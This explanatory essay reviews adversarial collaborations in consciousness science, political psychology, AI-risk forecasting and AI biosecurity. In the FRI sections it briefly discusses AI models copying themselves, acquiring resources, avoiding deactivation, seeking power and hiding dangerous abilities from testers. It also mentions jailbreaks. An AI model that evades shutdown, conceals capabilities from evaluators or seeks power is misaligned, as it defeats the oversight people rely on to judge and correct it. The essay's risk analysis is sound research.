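| How long does the activity last? | At the back, as long as the picture is visible | Prefrontal bursts when the picture appears and when it vanishes | IIT met its criterion. The second prefrontal burst was missing |
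| Which areas synchronise? | Visual areas at the back, throughout | Visual areas and prefrontal cortex, briefly | The registered measure supported neither |

The missing second burst was the worst result for workspace theory. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern. The same analysis found the pattern in ten electrodes elsewhere in the brain, so the method was probably sensitive enough to detect it. The consortium also asked how the prefrontal cortex could broadcast everything a person is conscious of if it carried so little information about orientation and none about which particular face or object was on the screen.

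For IIT, the main failure was the lack of sustained synchrony, because the theory says that connections within the network help to determine the experience. This finding was less secure because only 12 electrodes lay in the early visual areas, against 472 in the prefrontal cortex. IIT's success on duration was modest, since 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain tracked how long a picture stayed on screen. After the registered measure of synchrony supported neither theory, the team tried another that nobody had committed to in advance, and the electrode data then fitted workspace theory better.

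Both sides replied in commentaries published with the paper. Writing for IIT, Melanie Boly, Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi said the results corroborated the theory's overall claim that areas at the back of the brain are sufficient for consciousness. They accepted that the synchrony prediction had failed, but suggested that there were too few electrodes or that they themselves had specified the wrong frequency range. They also objected that the consortium had relaxed the registered rule for choosing electrodes. The consortium lists this change among its departures from the plan and attributes it to having too few electrodes in the relevant areas.

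Stanislas Dehaene, defending workspace theory, emphasized the first prefrontal burst, which that theory had predicted and IIT had not. He suggested that the second burst was missing because participants' minds had wandered before the picture vanished, since its disappearance gave them no useful information. He also objected that the experiment did not test IIT's mathematics, and that any physiologist would have expected visual areas to respond for as long as a picture was visible.

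These replies are not equally persuasive. The complaint about electrodes concerns a documented change to the plan and a shortage the consortium itself acknowledges. Dehaene explains the missing burst by challenging an auxiliary assumption of the protocol he co-authored, that people remain conscious of a picture for as long as it is in front of them. His explanation can be tested, since experimenters could make the disappearance more interesting, for instance by having the object slip behind a screen, and see whether the second burst appears. It is therefore not purely ad hoc, but it would be a stronger defence if Dehaene had said what a second failure would mean for the theory.

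Ferrante and colleagues had anticipated this problem. The experiment tested each theory's claims about brain areas, so a theorist could change those claims and keep the theory's mathematical or computational core. The team had criteria for each prediction but no formal method for combining the results into an overall judgement, and they call for one in the paper. They give no verdict on the two theories and invite readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

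The dispute became more bitter outside the project after the consortium announced initial results in June 2023. Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science* reported that 124 scholars signed an open letter that September calling IIT pseudoscience. They objected that the theory was getting attention its evidence didn't justify. According to ScienceAlert, media coverage of the June results had apparently prompted the letter. The philosopher David Chalmers, who co-authored the protocol and the later Nature paper, agreed that IIT had many problems but likened the word "pseudoscience" to dropping a nuclear bomb on a regional dispute.

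The registered predictions were about the location, duration and synchrony of brain activity, so they couldn't have settled the letter's argument over whether IIT deserved to be treated as a serious theory at all. The agreement between the two camps' leading theorists also didn't bind the rest of the field.

The scientific dispute has since moved to what the recordings can detect. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the experiment's more important lesson is about its measurements, not the usual complaint that the theories are too vague or too well defended. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), again including Koch and Tononi, describe a separate collaboration that tests the two theories in monkeys and mice. The animal work was already under way when the Nature paper appeared,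 and IIT's supporters had said it might resolve the question of synchrony. If those experiments also find no sustained synchrony, the shortage of electrodes will be a much weaker explanation.

### When the agreed test is peripheral

INTREPID, another adversarial collaboration on consciousness, compares three theories: IIT, neurorepresentationalism and a theory based on active inference. The Templeton World Charity Foundation funds the project. According to the active inference theory, what a person is conscious of can change only if they actively sample the world, for example by moving their eyes or shifting their attention. In *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) describe two experiments designed mainly to test this theory.

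Both experiments use an illusion in which a still object at the edge of vision seems to disappear while a pattern moves around it. In one condition, participants look towards the place where the object vanished. In the other, they keep their eyes still, and the display moves so that their eyes receive the same input. The first experiment measures how long the object takes to reappear. Active inference predicts with confidence that it will reappear sooner when people move their eyes. The other two theories predict, with less confidence, either the same result or no difference.

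Robinson and colleagues say this is because the three theories try to explain different things, so an experiment that directly tests one may have little to do with the others. Supporters of the other theories then need auxiliary assumptions to make any prediction, and they have less confidence in that prediction. Looking for a test on which every theory has a prediction can also lead to a compromise that isn't very relevant to any of them, such as a test of a particular response by nerve cells instead of something central to consciousness.

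One result of such a test can be much more informative than the other. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that active inference gives a 90% chance that the object returns sooner when people move their eyes, and a rival theory gives 60%. If it does return sooner, the odds shift towards active inference by a factor of only 1.5 (0.9/0.6). If it doesn't, they shift towards the rival by a factor of four (0.4/0.1). The rival's supporters can therefore accept the expected result with little loss of confidence in their theory.

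INTREPID is running several experiments, each aimed mainly at one theory, and has the theorists register their confidence in every prediction. A Bayesian analysis can then combine the results, giving more weight to failures of confident predictions. This improves on Cogitate, which left readers to weigh the results themselves. The disadvantage is that Robinson and colleagues ask everyone to withhold judgement until all the experiments are finished. The consortium formed in late 2020 and was still collecting data for this part of the project when the protocol appeared in December 2025.

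### Ideology and belief rigidity

Political psychologists have argued for decades about whether conservatives are more rigid in their thinking than liberals. Some say they are, others think all political groups are about equally rigid, and a third group links rigidity to extremism on either side. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*, brought together researchers who had published work supporting each view. A moderator who had not led any such work or helped design the study ran the analyses.

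To decide what to measure, the team first listed 44 ways in which researchers had measured rigidity, and each adversary rated every one for quality and hidden political bias. The adversaries unanimously approved only one, which was how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence. The team then ran a pretest with about 2,000 people to help find balanced pairs of political statements, and sources that liberals and conservatives trusted about equally. In one pair, the first statement was that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents, and the second was that state economies do better under Republican governors.

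In two preregistered studies with 6,181 participants in total, people rated the accuracy of statements from 0 to 100, read evidence supporting them and rated them again. Most people moved their ratings in the direction of the evidence. Liberals moved by an average of 20.4 points in the first study and 14.7 in the second, while conservatives moved by 17.7 and 12.8. In the combined samples, each standard deviation increase in self-rated conservatism was associated with about 0.6 to 1.0 points less movement, and each standard deviation increase in extremism with about 1.0 to 1.5 points less. There was no significant link between conservatism and rigidity when conservatism was measured by attitudes to specific political issues.

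The whole team agreed on the size and direction of these effects. Moderates were the least rigid. If any group stood out as rigid, it was the right, especially the far right, but the differences were too small to be of much practical use. They recommended that researchers, themselves included, stop asking who is more rigid and study when ideology matters.

The result is clear for a literature full of strong and conflicting claims, but the authors still expected people to interpret it differently. Those who believe in rigidity of the right can point out that the same pattern appeared in both studies, while defenders of symmetry can reply that the effects were close to zero. The team deliberately didn't set a minimum effect size that would count as meaningful, partly because earlier research offered no clear benchmark and partly because they saw interpretation as part of the exchange. A threshold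 chosen beforehand might have been arbitrary, but it would have prevented this disagreement. The finding also applies only to the one measure that survived, so researchers who prefer any of the other 43 can say the question is still open.

A more recent project did report convergence. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, published in June 2026, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues studied why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. The two camps disagreed about whether the overestimate is larger when the faces belong to people who are also a minority in the viewer's own community. Language models organised the competing claims and drafted possible experiments, which the researchers refined. In two preregistered experiments the overestimate was larger for those faces, and the camps' confidence in the key hypotheses converged once they saw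 the data. The study had no comparison group without AI, so it doesn't show that the models caused the convergence. The narrow question may have mattered more, because the camps disagreed about an effect that an experiment could test, whereas Cogitate's theorists were defending whole theories.

### What carries over to AI risk

Much of the procedure would transfer easily. AI sceptics and concerned experts could list the available capability tests and strike out any that either side considers irrelevant, as the rigidity researchers did with their 44 measures. They would have to watch for INTREPID's problem, since a test that everyone accepts may have no bearing on anyone's risk estimate. They could also agree beforehand on how large an effect has to be to matter and on how to combine several results. The rigidity study left room for rival readings because it had no agreed threshold for effect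 size, and Cogitate did because it had no agreed way to combine its results.

Experiments are harder to replace in research on AI risk than in neuroscience. When too few electrodes left the question of synchrony open, an animal study was already under way, and researchers can run another if its results are unclear too. Nobody can rerun the next few decades to see how often AI leads to a catastrophe. Researchers can repeat a trial of whether an AI system helps novices in a laboratory, but such a trial tests only one step in the argument. AI also changes quickly, so the model that the two sides agreed to test will probably be obsolete after a five-year study, whereas brain areas will be much the same.

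IIT and workspace theory made predictions that could fail. But two people who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and 10% have not made conflicting predictions about any particular test, and no result short of the catastrophe would refute either estimate. FRI's collaboration on AI risk therefore used conditional forecasts in place of the psychologists' experiments.

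## An eight-week collaboration between AI risk sceptics and concerned experts

In April and May 2023, FRI paid 22 people who disagreed sharply about the dangers of AI to look together for questions whose answers could change their minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier FRI tournament in which four months of discussion had barely changed the views of specialists or generalists. Rosenberg and colleagues reported the 2023 project's results in March 2024, and an article on the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the December 2025 issue of *Risk Analysis*.

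### Participants and tasks

The 11 sceptics came from that tournament, where each had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well. FRI expected them to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended the first candidates for this group. Others came from the wider effective altruism community, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

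All 22 participants forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the world economy produced less than $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below a million. One sceptic worked out that an economy that small implied the deaths of about 85% of humanity, and lowered their forecast from 0.3% to 0.2%.

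The sceptics prepared by reading Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays and other material on AI risk. Most attended three question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Both sides argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with an opponent, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls. FRI asked for three to ten hours of work a week. Over the whole project, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31.

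### How far the forecasts moved

The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. This narrowed the gap of roughly 25 percentage points by about five, but some of the change came from events outside the project. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said that in the months after OpenAI released GPT-4, governments or the public were taking AI risk more seriously than they had expected. One of those three went from 60% to 30%. Of the other three, one had decided that humanity's record of wiping out related species was less bleak than they had thought, one now gave more weight to AI takeovers that people survive, and one gave no reason.

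Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. One sceptic, who had started at one in a hundred million, said on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance of changing the forecast in the next seven years, almost certainly upwards. The sceptic then realised that this meant the forecast was already too low, and raised it tenfold. Without using a formula, the sceptic had applied the rule that a coherent forecaster cannot expect their own forecast to rise on average.

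The policy-driven changes cast some doubt on the method. When FRI asked concerned participants how they would react to particular policies, they often expected to change their estimates very little. The median answer was that a US law requiring tests of AI systems before release would make no difference. Yet several then changed their estimates substantially in response to signs of political attention well short of a law. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that this looks inconsistent. The comparison involves only a few people, and the news they reacted to was not exactly what the questions had described, but it is a rare chance to compare stated updates with actual ones.

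### From 250 ideas to 37 questions

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Every two weeks FRI picked around 11, turned them into questions and asked for quick forecasts, about ten minutes each. This produced 33 questions. Participants then spent about an hour each on four more carefully worded questions, some new versions of earlier ones. Nearly all had to resolve by 2030.

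FRI then ranked the questions by value of information for each group, and by value of discrimination for each of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

The table shows the median answers to some of these questions. A negative figure in the last column means the median pair should expect to disagree more once the answer is known.

| Will this happen by 2030? | Probability (concerned) | Probability (sceptics) | Risk if yes (concerned) | Risk if yes (sceptics) | Disagreement removed |
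|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds dangerous capabilities | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1.00% | 5.35% |
| The computing needed for a leading AI result falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 2% | 32% | 0.30% | 1.43% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.10% | 0.09% |
| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 70% | 25% | 0.12% | −1.01% |
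| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% | −1.64% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% | −10.33% |

### The leading crux, step by step

METR, which tests AI systems for catastrophic risks, was called ARC Evals at the time. The question was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation when operating outside a controlled environment. The evidence had to come from real conditions or a close simulation. The question was the best convergent crux for 33 of the 121 pairs, and the ten-minute version was best for another 16.

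Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the calculation with the median pair, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, puts the risk at 0.20% and Yael puts it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If the answer is yes, Blake's estimate rises to 0.22% and Yael's to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30.3 points. If it is no, Blake's falls to 0.196% and Yael's to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to 19.2 points. Blake puts the probability of a yes at 15% and Yael puts it at 31.5%, which FRI's formula combines into 22.17%.

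With those weights, FRI's measure of disagreement falls by 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues express this as a fall from 22.7 points to 21.48. They seem to have applied the percentage to the original gap, because averaging the two possible gaps gives 21.66 points, a fall of 4.6%. Either way, the best crux removes about one point of the 22.7-point gap. The expected gap shrinks by about 1.8 points on Blake's probabilities but hardly changes on Yael's, since Blake's estimate barely depends on the answer.

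The narrowing from the project's strongest crux comes almost entirely from the case where evaluators don't find these abilities, because years of progress without them would somewhat reassure Yael. Finding them would make both of them more worried and widen the gap between them, whether the gap is measured in points or as a ratio.

Some sceptics promised much larger updates. Gus would go from 0.5% to 5%, and Kim from 0.02% to 5%, on the grounds that a self-copying AI would be very hard to track down. But Kim gave the finding only a 0.1% chance, so was unlikely ever to have to make that update.

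The concerned participants disagreed about what a yes would mean. Five would raise their risk estimates by between 5 and 20 percentage points. Two would lower theirs considerably, including Ume, who would drop from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that a hostile AI clever enough to do all this would probably not reveal it to testers, so an AI that did reveal it was probably well disposed to people. Others thought that a yes would show evaluations were working, or would prompt governments to act. Each interpretation depends on an assumption about AI systems or institutions that the test would not check.

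### Why most other milestones ranked low

The METR question ranked high because the two sides expected different answers and many people on both sides would change their risk estimates in response to the result. The sceptics' main complaint was that arguments for AI risk were theoretical, and many of them would accept a demonstration of dangerous abilities as evidence. The concerned participants thought these abilities were likely enough to emerge that failing to find them would also shift their estimates.

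For most capability milestones, the two groups either gave similar probabilities or did not expect the result to change their risk estimates. They gave almost the same probability that AI would write long programs without bugs. They differed somewhat over US economic growth, but the median member of each group said that growth of 4% would not affect their estimate. More than half of the participants in both groups saw no clear link between such growth and AI risk, and some pointed out that the US economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s.

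Much faster economic growth would change most participants' risk estimates, but they disagreed about the direction. FRI asked whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median sceptic 2%, and every concerned participant gave it a higher probability than any sceptic did. Across both groups, ten people would become more worried if it happened, eight would become less worried and four would not change. Vincent, in the concerned group, would put the risk at 60% with such growth and 13.9% without it, reasoning that AI useful enough to transform the economy has a lot in common with AI that could destroy humanity. Stella, in the same group, gave 1% with it and 19.8% without it, seeing such growth as a sign that people had learned to control very capable systems. Of all the questions, this one had the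 highest value of information for the concerned group, but it was expected to increase the median pair's disagreement by about 5%.

An important topic can still rank low. Both groups thought a great deal depended on instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. Yet the median person in each group would not have changed their risk estimate in response to four peer-reviewed demonstrations of it in AI models. One participant thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce, and another said the forecast depended so much on who was judging that it was close to meaningless.

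### What each side wanted to know

The sceptics' best questions were largely about whether AI could do real damage. One was whether leading superforecasters would think it at least 90% likely that a technology capable of causing extinction would exist by 2100. Others were whether an AI would swing a democratic election on its own initiative, and whether a developer would try to shut down an expensive system after it had sought power. This fits their view that killing everyone is very difficult and that nobody has shown that AI systems want power.

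Concerned participants cared more about whether researchers could make AI safe. Their median estimate would fall to 2% if most people who had thought carefully about the alignment problem (how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) agreed on a solution in principle. Both groups gave this a median chance of 5%, but the median sceptic's estimate would not change if it happened. War between major powers, another of the concerned group's leading cruxes, would raise that group's median estimate to 40%.

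Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that investigating one side's uncertainties would often do little to persuade the other. That seems right for most of the list, but the two sides' uncertainties overlap more than the ranking suggests. The METR question ranked eighth for the sceptics by raw value of information but second by the share of each person's uncertainty it would remove, so it mattered to both sides on the second measure.

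### Four explanations for the lasting disagreement

FRI examined four possible reasons why the two sides still disagreed. One was that they had not engaged properly or didn't understand each other. In a survey at the end, each group listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists largely matched. For example, both groups said that sceptics doubt theories without evidence and think extinction would require many things to go wrong. Seven sceptics and six concerned participants were satisfied with the opposing group; one sceptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied. Some participants still thought their opponents had misunderstood them.

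The report calls this "moderate" evidence against misunderstanding in its summary and "strong" evidence in its conclusion. "Moderate" is more accurate, because the project's own staff judged how well the lists matched, and a person can repeat an argument without understanding why anyone finds it convincing.

Another possible explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that any one near-term question could account for only about 5–10% of the disagreement, though they add that better questions may exist. Their evidence also concerns one question at a time. Ten questions that each account for 5% of the disagreement might together account for half of it, or for little more than 5% if their answers are closely linked.

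The third explanation, different long-term expectations, has more support. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. But they disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, compared with 2450 for the sceptics, three of whom said never. Sceptics attributed the delay to important tasks that would still need people, slow progress in robotics, a shortage of suitable training data, and the chance that society would decide against using powerful AI widely.

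FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or very low well-being in the typical country. The two groups' median answers were much closer on this question.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

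The median for the whole period comes from a separate answer, so the rows above it don't add up to it. The last row differs from the original question in both the range of outcomes and the length of time. At the end of the project, the concerned median for existential catastrophe was about 170 times the sceptics'. Widening the range of outcomes while keeping the 2100 deadline cuts that ratio to 4.6, and extending the deadline cuts it to 1.3. In percentage points, however, the gap goes from 20 to 27 and then to 10, so only the longer period narrows it. The agreement is also weaker than it looks, since the sceptics' median chance of avoiding all these outcomes, 70%, was higher than three quarters of the concerned group's answers. Many sceptics still took the risk seriously, and one said that even a 1% risk was high.

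FRI's last explanation was a difference in worldview that goes beyond AI. Sceptics tended to expect slow change and distrust long chains of theory. Concerned participants were more willing to rely on theory, and many started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others. According to Teshi, a concerned participant, sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities to get a low chance of extinction, while concerned people list the things that must go right for humanity to survive and get a low chance of survival.

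The groups' answers about their peers are the best evidence for this explanation. Among questions resolving by 2030, the most informative one for the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk at 5% or more in 2030. For the concerned group, it was whether three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would ignore the result, so it was expected to increase disagreement by about 10%.

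Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would probably take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign that surprising evidence had appeared, rather than simply deferring to them. If so, the answer is sensible but not very useful for planning research, because it doesn't identify that evidence. It replaces a question about AI with one about what would persuade superforecasters or alignment researchers.

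### Objections and replies

With 11 people in each group, chance could easily affect the rankings. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) checked this by repeatedly drawing new groups of 11 from the same participants. The concerned group's top questions held up well. The sceptics' top question beat each of the others in only about 75% of the draws, and the order of many lower questions was mostly noise. FRI had also excluded four sets of forecasts on that top question as incoherent or implausible, more than on any other. It has released the anonymised forecasts and its analysis code.

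Resampling the same participants can't correct for how FRI chose them. FRI selected the two groups because they disagreed, so the gap between them doesn't show how divided experts are in general. Most of the sceptics were professional-standard generalist forecasters, while everyone in the concerned group was a domain expert, so what looks like a difference in worldview may partly be a difference in training.

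The unequal hours matter less than they seem to. Rosenberg and colleagues reply that everyone worked at least 25 hours, and that the sceptics had extra reading and sessions but also chose to spend longer on their forecasts. The sceptics had 80 hours to absorb the case for AI risk and their median forecast rose by only 0.02 percentage points, so unfamiliarity with that case probably doesn't explain their low forecasts. However, FRI gave the sceptics a reading list from the concerned side and describes no equivalent for the concerned group, so the project was a better test of whether the standard arguments would persuade sceptics than of whether sceptical arguments would persuade the concerned group.

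The most damaging objection is that the wording was vague. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found its emphasis on extinction misleading, because he or she thought extinction much less likely than other extremely bad outcomes. FRI had partly anticipated this by asking about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, still a very large gap. The same reader asked whether AI would have "displaced" humans if people chose to follow the advice of AI systems that served their interests, or gradually merged with machines. FRI has no good answer to that, and the 400-year difference in the groups' dates may partly reflect different readings of the question.

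The leading crux has a similar weakness, because people who picture harder or easier versions of its test for evading deactivation are forecasting different events. Another reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post argued that, for models built to run on specialised hardware, one version of the test would be much harder than the other two requirements and would take a team of human engineers to complete.

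Giving participants more time could also change their answers considerably. One question asked about two AI-caused disasters, the second larger than the first. In the ten-minute version, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37% if this happened. In the hour-long version, the median was 17%, below their starting estimate, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Even on the METR question, the concerned group's estimate fell from a 40% chance to 25% with more time. Participants answered 33 of the 37 questions only in the ten-minute version, so the lower part of the ranking is not very reliable.

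### Resolution and a possible resurvey

A panel must decide how several of the 37 questions resolve. One asked whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem, or an unsolved problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list. For the answer to be yes, researchers at Open Philanthropy must judge that prompts to an AI system produced the key pieces of the solution.

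The sceptics gave a yes a 20% chance, and the concerned group gave it 10%. But the median sceptic expected to learn nothing about AI risk from it, and for the median pair it was a slightly divergent crux. By the participants' own figures, a yes should leave their dispute roughly unchanged. Someone who became much more worried after a yes could fairly reply that the question mentioned only a solution by 2030, and that they learned more from when and how the proof was found than from the bare answer.

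Participants would have to be surveyed again to check whether they keep to their figures, and the 2024 report includes no such survey. Rosenberg and colleagues look instead to 2030, when most of the questions resolve and the two sides' short-run forecasts can be compared. They leave open how much accurate short-run forecasts should count in favour of anyone's estimate for 2100. The METR question can resolve as yes before 2030, but only if an evaluator concludes that leading models have all three abilities.

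## A survey of biosecurity experts whose predicted dates were overtaken

One of the conditions in FRI's survey of biological risk was met about two months after the last answers came in, whereas the participants in FRI's AI collaboration may have to wait until 2030 to find out whether they keep to their figures. FRI polled the survey's respondents between December 2024 and February 2025, TIME reported, and published the study that July. By April, OpenAI's o3 had reached a level on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) that most respondents had not expected from any AI before 2030. They had also estimated the risk of an epidemic if an AI reached that level.

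### The respondents and the questions

FRI surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, attendees of workshops on AI and biosecurity, and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. Twenty-seven of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity only and eight in laboratory biology only. More than three quarters had a doctorate. FRI invited the superforecasters because they had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

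FRI's main question was how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. FRI then described 13 scenarios in which a language model had achieved a particular result in the first quarter of 2026, and asked for the same probability in each. In one, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% at baseline and 1.5% in that scenario. According to Williams and colleagues, several other capabilities also raised the median to 1.5%, and the superforecasters' results were similar.

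FRI also asked when AI would reach these levels, and most experts thought it likely to happen between 2030 and 2040.

In a later FRI survey with a similar question, Parry and colleagues counted epidemics from accidental laboratory releases as human-caused, along with those from deliberate releases. If respondents to the earlier survey understood "human-caused" the same way, part of their 0.3% estimate reflected the risk of accidents rather than attacks.

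### How the VCT works

According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists submitted more than 500 questions based on problems from their own experiments. Each virologist had at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was almost six years. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions in a double-blind process. SecureBio then removed any question that a non-expert could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. The test excludes general molecular and cell biology methods and a small amount of virology that SecureBio judged too hazardous.

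Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The test can be open-ended or multiple-choice. The correct answer is the one a few virologists agreed on, so a score is the share of questions on which a person or model agrees with them.

SecureBio gave each virologist questions from their stated specialities and compared their results with the models' results on the same questions. The virologists' 22.1% average comes from these tailored sets, whereas o3's 43.8% is its score on the whole test. On the virologists' own questions, o3 did better than 94% of them. The first model to beat the median virologist was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, about ten months before FRI began asking when AI would overtake a top team.

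A team of experts is harder to match than an individual because its members can pool what they know. SecureBio found individual virologists worse than expected at identifying the expert consensus, which suggests that several working together would do better. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records a $37,000 grant, awarded in March 2025, to measure how a group of experts performs on the test. FRI and SecureBio concluded that o3 matched the best of five teams.

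Williams and colleagues ran the team comparison because the survey had shown how much the experts thought such a result would matter. The respondents therefore could not have adjusted their forecasts to fit the outcome. But to predict a date, they had to guess how well a top team would score as well as how quickly AI would improve, so some of their error may come from overestimating virologists. An expert who underestimated AI should probably be more worried about what else it can do, whereas one who overestimated virologists has mainly learned that a top team's score was easier to match than it sounded.

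The comparison with a team also depends on who was in the five teams, and the best of 50 teams would probably have scored higher. Later models make this less of a concern. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all outperform human experts in the experts' own areas of virology. But scores from different dates are not always comparable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* covers only the 107 text questions, on which experts averaged 21.1%, from a version of the test with 279 questions.

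FRI thought AI had probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats. This claim is weaker than the one about the VCT, for which FRI had a direct comparison with people. A second success does not add another 1.2 percentage points to the risk, because the same underlying ability could produce both results. An expert who had already raised their estimate because of the VCT might have little reason to raise it again.

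### What safeguards might do

FRI also asked the experts to suppose that AI had enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise living influenza virus, and to say how two kinds of safeguard would change the risk. The first would require developers to keep the most capable models proprietary, so that outsiders couldn't download them, and to protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The second would legally require companies that make synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids to screen their customers and orders. No such legal requirement existed when TIME covered the study.

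The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if half of non-experts could make the virus, and at 0.4% if both kinds of safeguard were also in place. The safeguards therefore removed about nine tenths of the risk that the capability had added (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). They also brought the risk close to the baseline in the 10% scenario.

This is encouraging, but it depends on how well the respondents assumed the safeguards would work. A biologist may be good at judging what screening DNA orders would achieve but much worse at judging how long a model's protections would hold against determined users. Like any conditional forecast about regulation, the 0.4% may also differ from the causal effect of the rules.

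The 1.25% is also puzzling beside the 1.5% for the VCT, because half of all amateurs making a live virus seems much closer to an epidemic than AI answering questions as well as a good team. Perhaps respondents thought that skill at troubleshooting would help trained people with many viruses, while the influenza scenario concerned amateurs and one virus. The medians may also come from different people, and a difference of a quarter of a percentage point could easily be noise. But the experts may have given a figure a little above 1% to any scenario that sounded like a serious advance. If so, the 1.5% reflects their feelings about AI being good at virology in general much more than the specific test.

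### Are the two numbers coherent?

An expert whose estimates equal the two medians can give AI at most a 20% chance of matching the top team by early 2026, according to the upper bound from probability theory. Even 20% is too high in practice, because it requires zero risk if AI falls short, and people could cause an epidemic without AI. The table shows the probability of a match that the expert must assign for several values of the risk if AI falls short.

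| Risk if AI does not match the top team | Probability of a match |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 14.3% |
| 0.2% | 7.7% |
| 0.25% | 4.0% |

These probabilities fit the dates respondents gave. Someone who expects AI to match the top team after 2030 might well give it a 5% or 10% chance of doing so by early 2026. The baseline of 0.3% was low partly because this expert thought such capable AI was unlikely to arrive so soon. Once it has arrived, the expert has to raise their estimate to 1.5% or explain why they no longer accept the 1.5% figure.

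A group's median forecasts can violate the bound even if every member's forecasts satisfy it. The next table shows individually coherent forecasts from three invented experts.

| | Baseline risk | Risk if AI matches the team | Probability of a match | Increase in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 5% | 15-fold |
| Expert 2 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 50% | 1.7-fold |
| Expert 3 | 2% | 3% | 50% | 1.5-fold |
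| **Median** | **0.3%** | **1.5%** | **50%** | **1.7-fold** |

The three median probabilities would be incoherent if one person held them all, since 50% is far above the limit of 20%. The example also shows a problem with calling the survey's result a fivefold increase. The two medians in the example also differ by a factor of five, but none of its experts expects a fivefold increase, and the typical one expects the risk to rise by about two thirds. Finding how much a typical respondent would update requires comparing each person's two answers and taking the median of those changes.

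The 1.5% is still a prediction about the group. If all three experts learned that AI had matched the team, and nothing else relevant, their new estimates would be 1.5%, 0.5% and 3%, with a median of 1.5%. The same holds for FRI's 46 experts.

### Is the risk now 1.5%?

TIME came close to saying so on 1 July 2025, in a headline that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely. The article said that recent developments could have made human-caused pandemics five times more likely than a year earlier. *In the Loop* (Perrigo, 2025) repeated this in the print edition later that month.

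The survey doesn't support the comparison with a year earlier, because the 0.3% was a forecast for 2028, not an estimate of the risk in 2024. The forecast took account of the chance that AI would not be very capable by 2028. TIME also said that safeguards could return the risk to 0.4%, without mentioning that the experts had started from the influenza scenario and a risk of 1.25%. Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, was more cautious in the same article, saying that near-term AI could meaningfully increase the risk.

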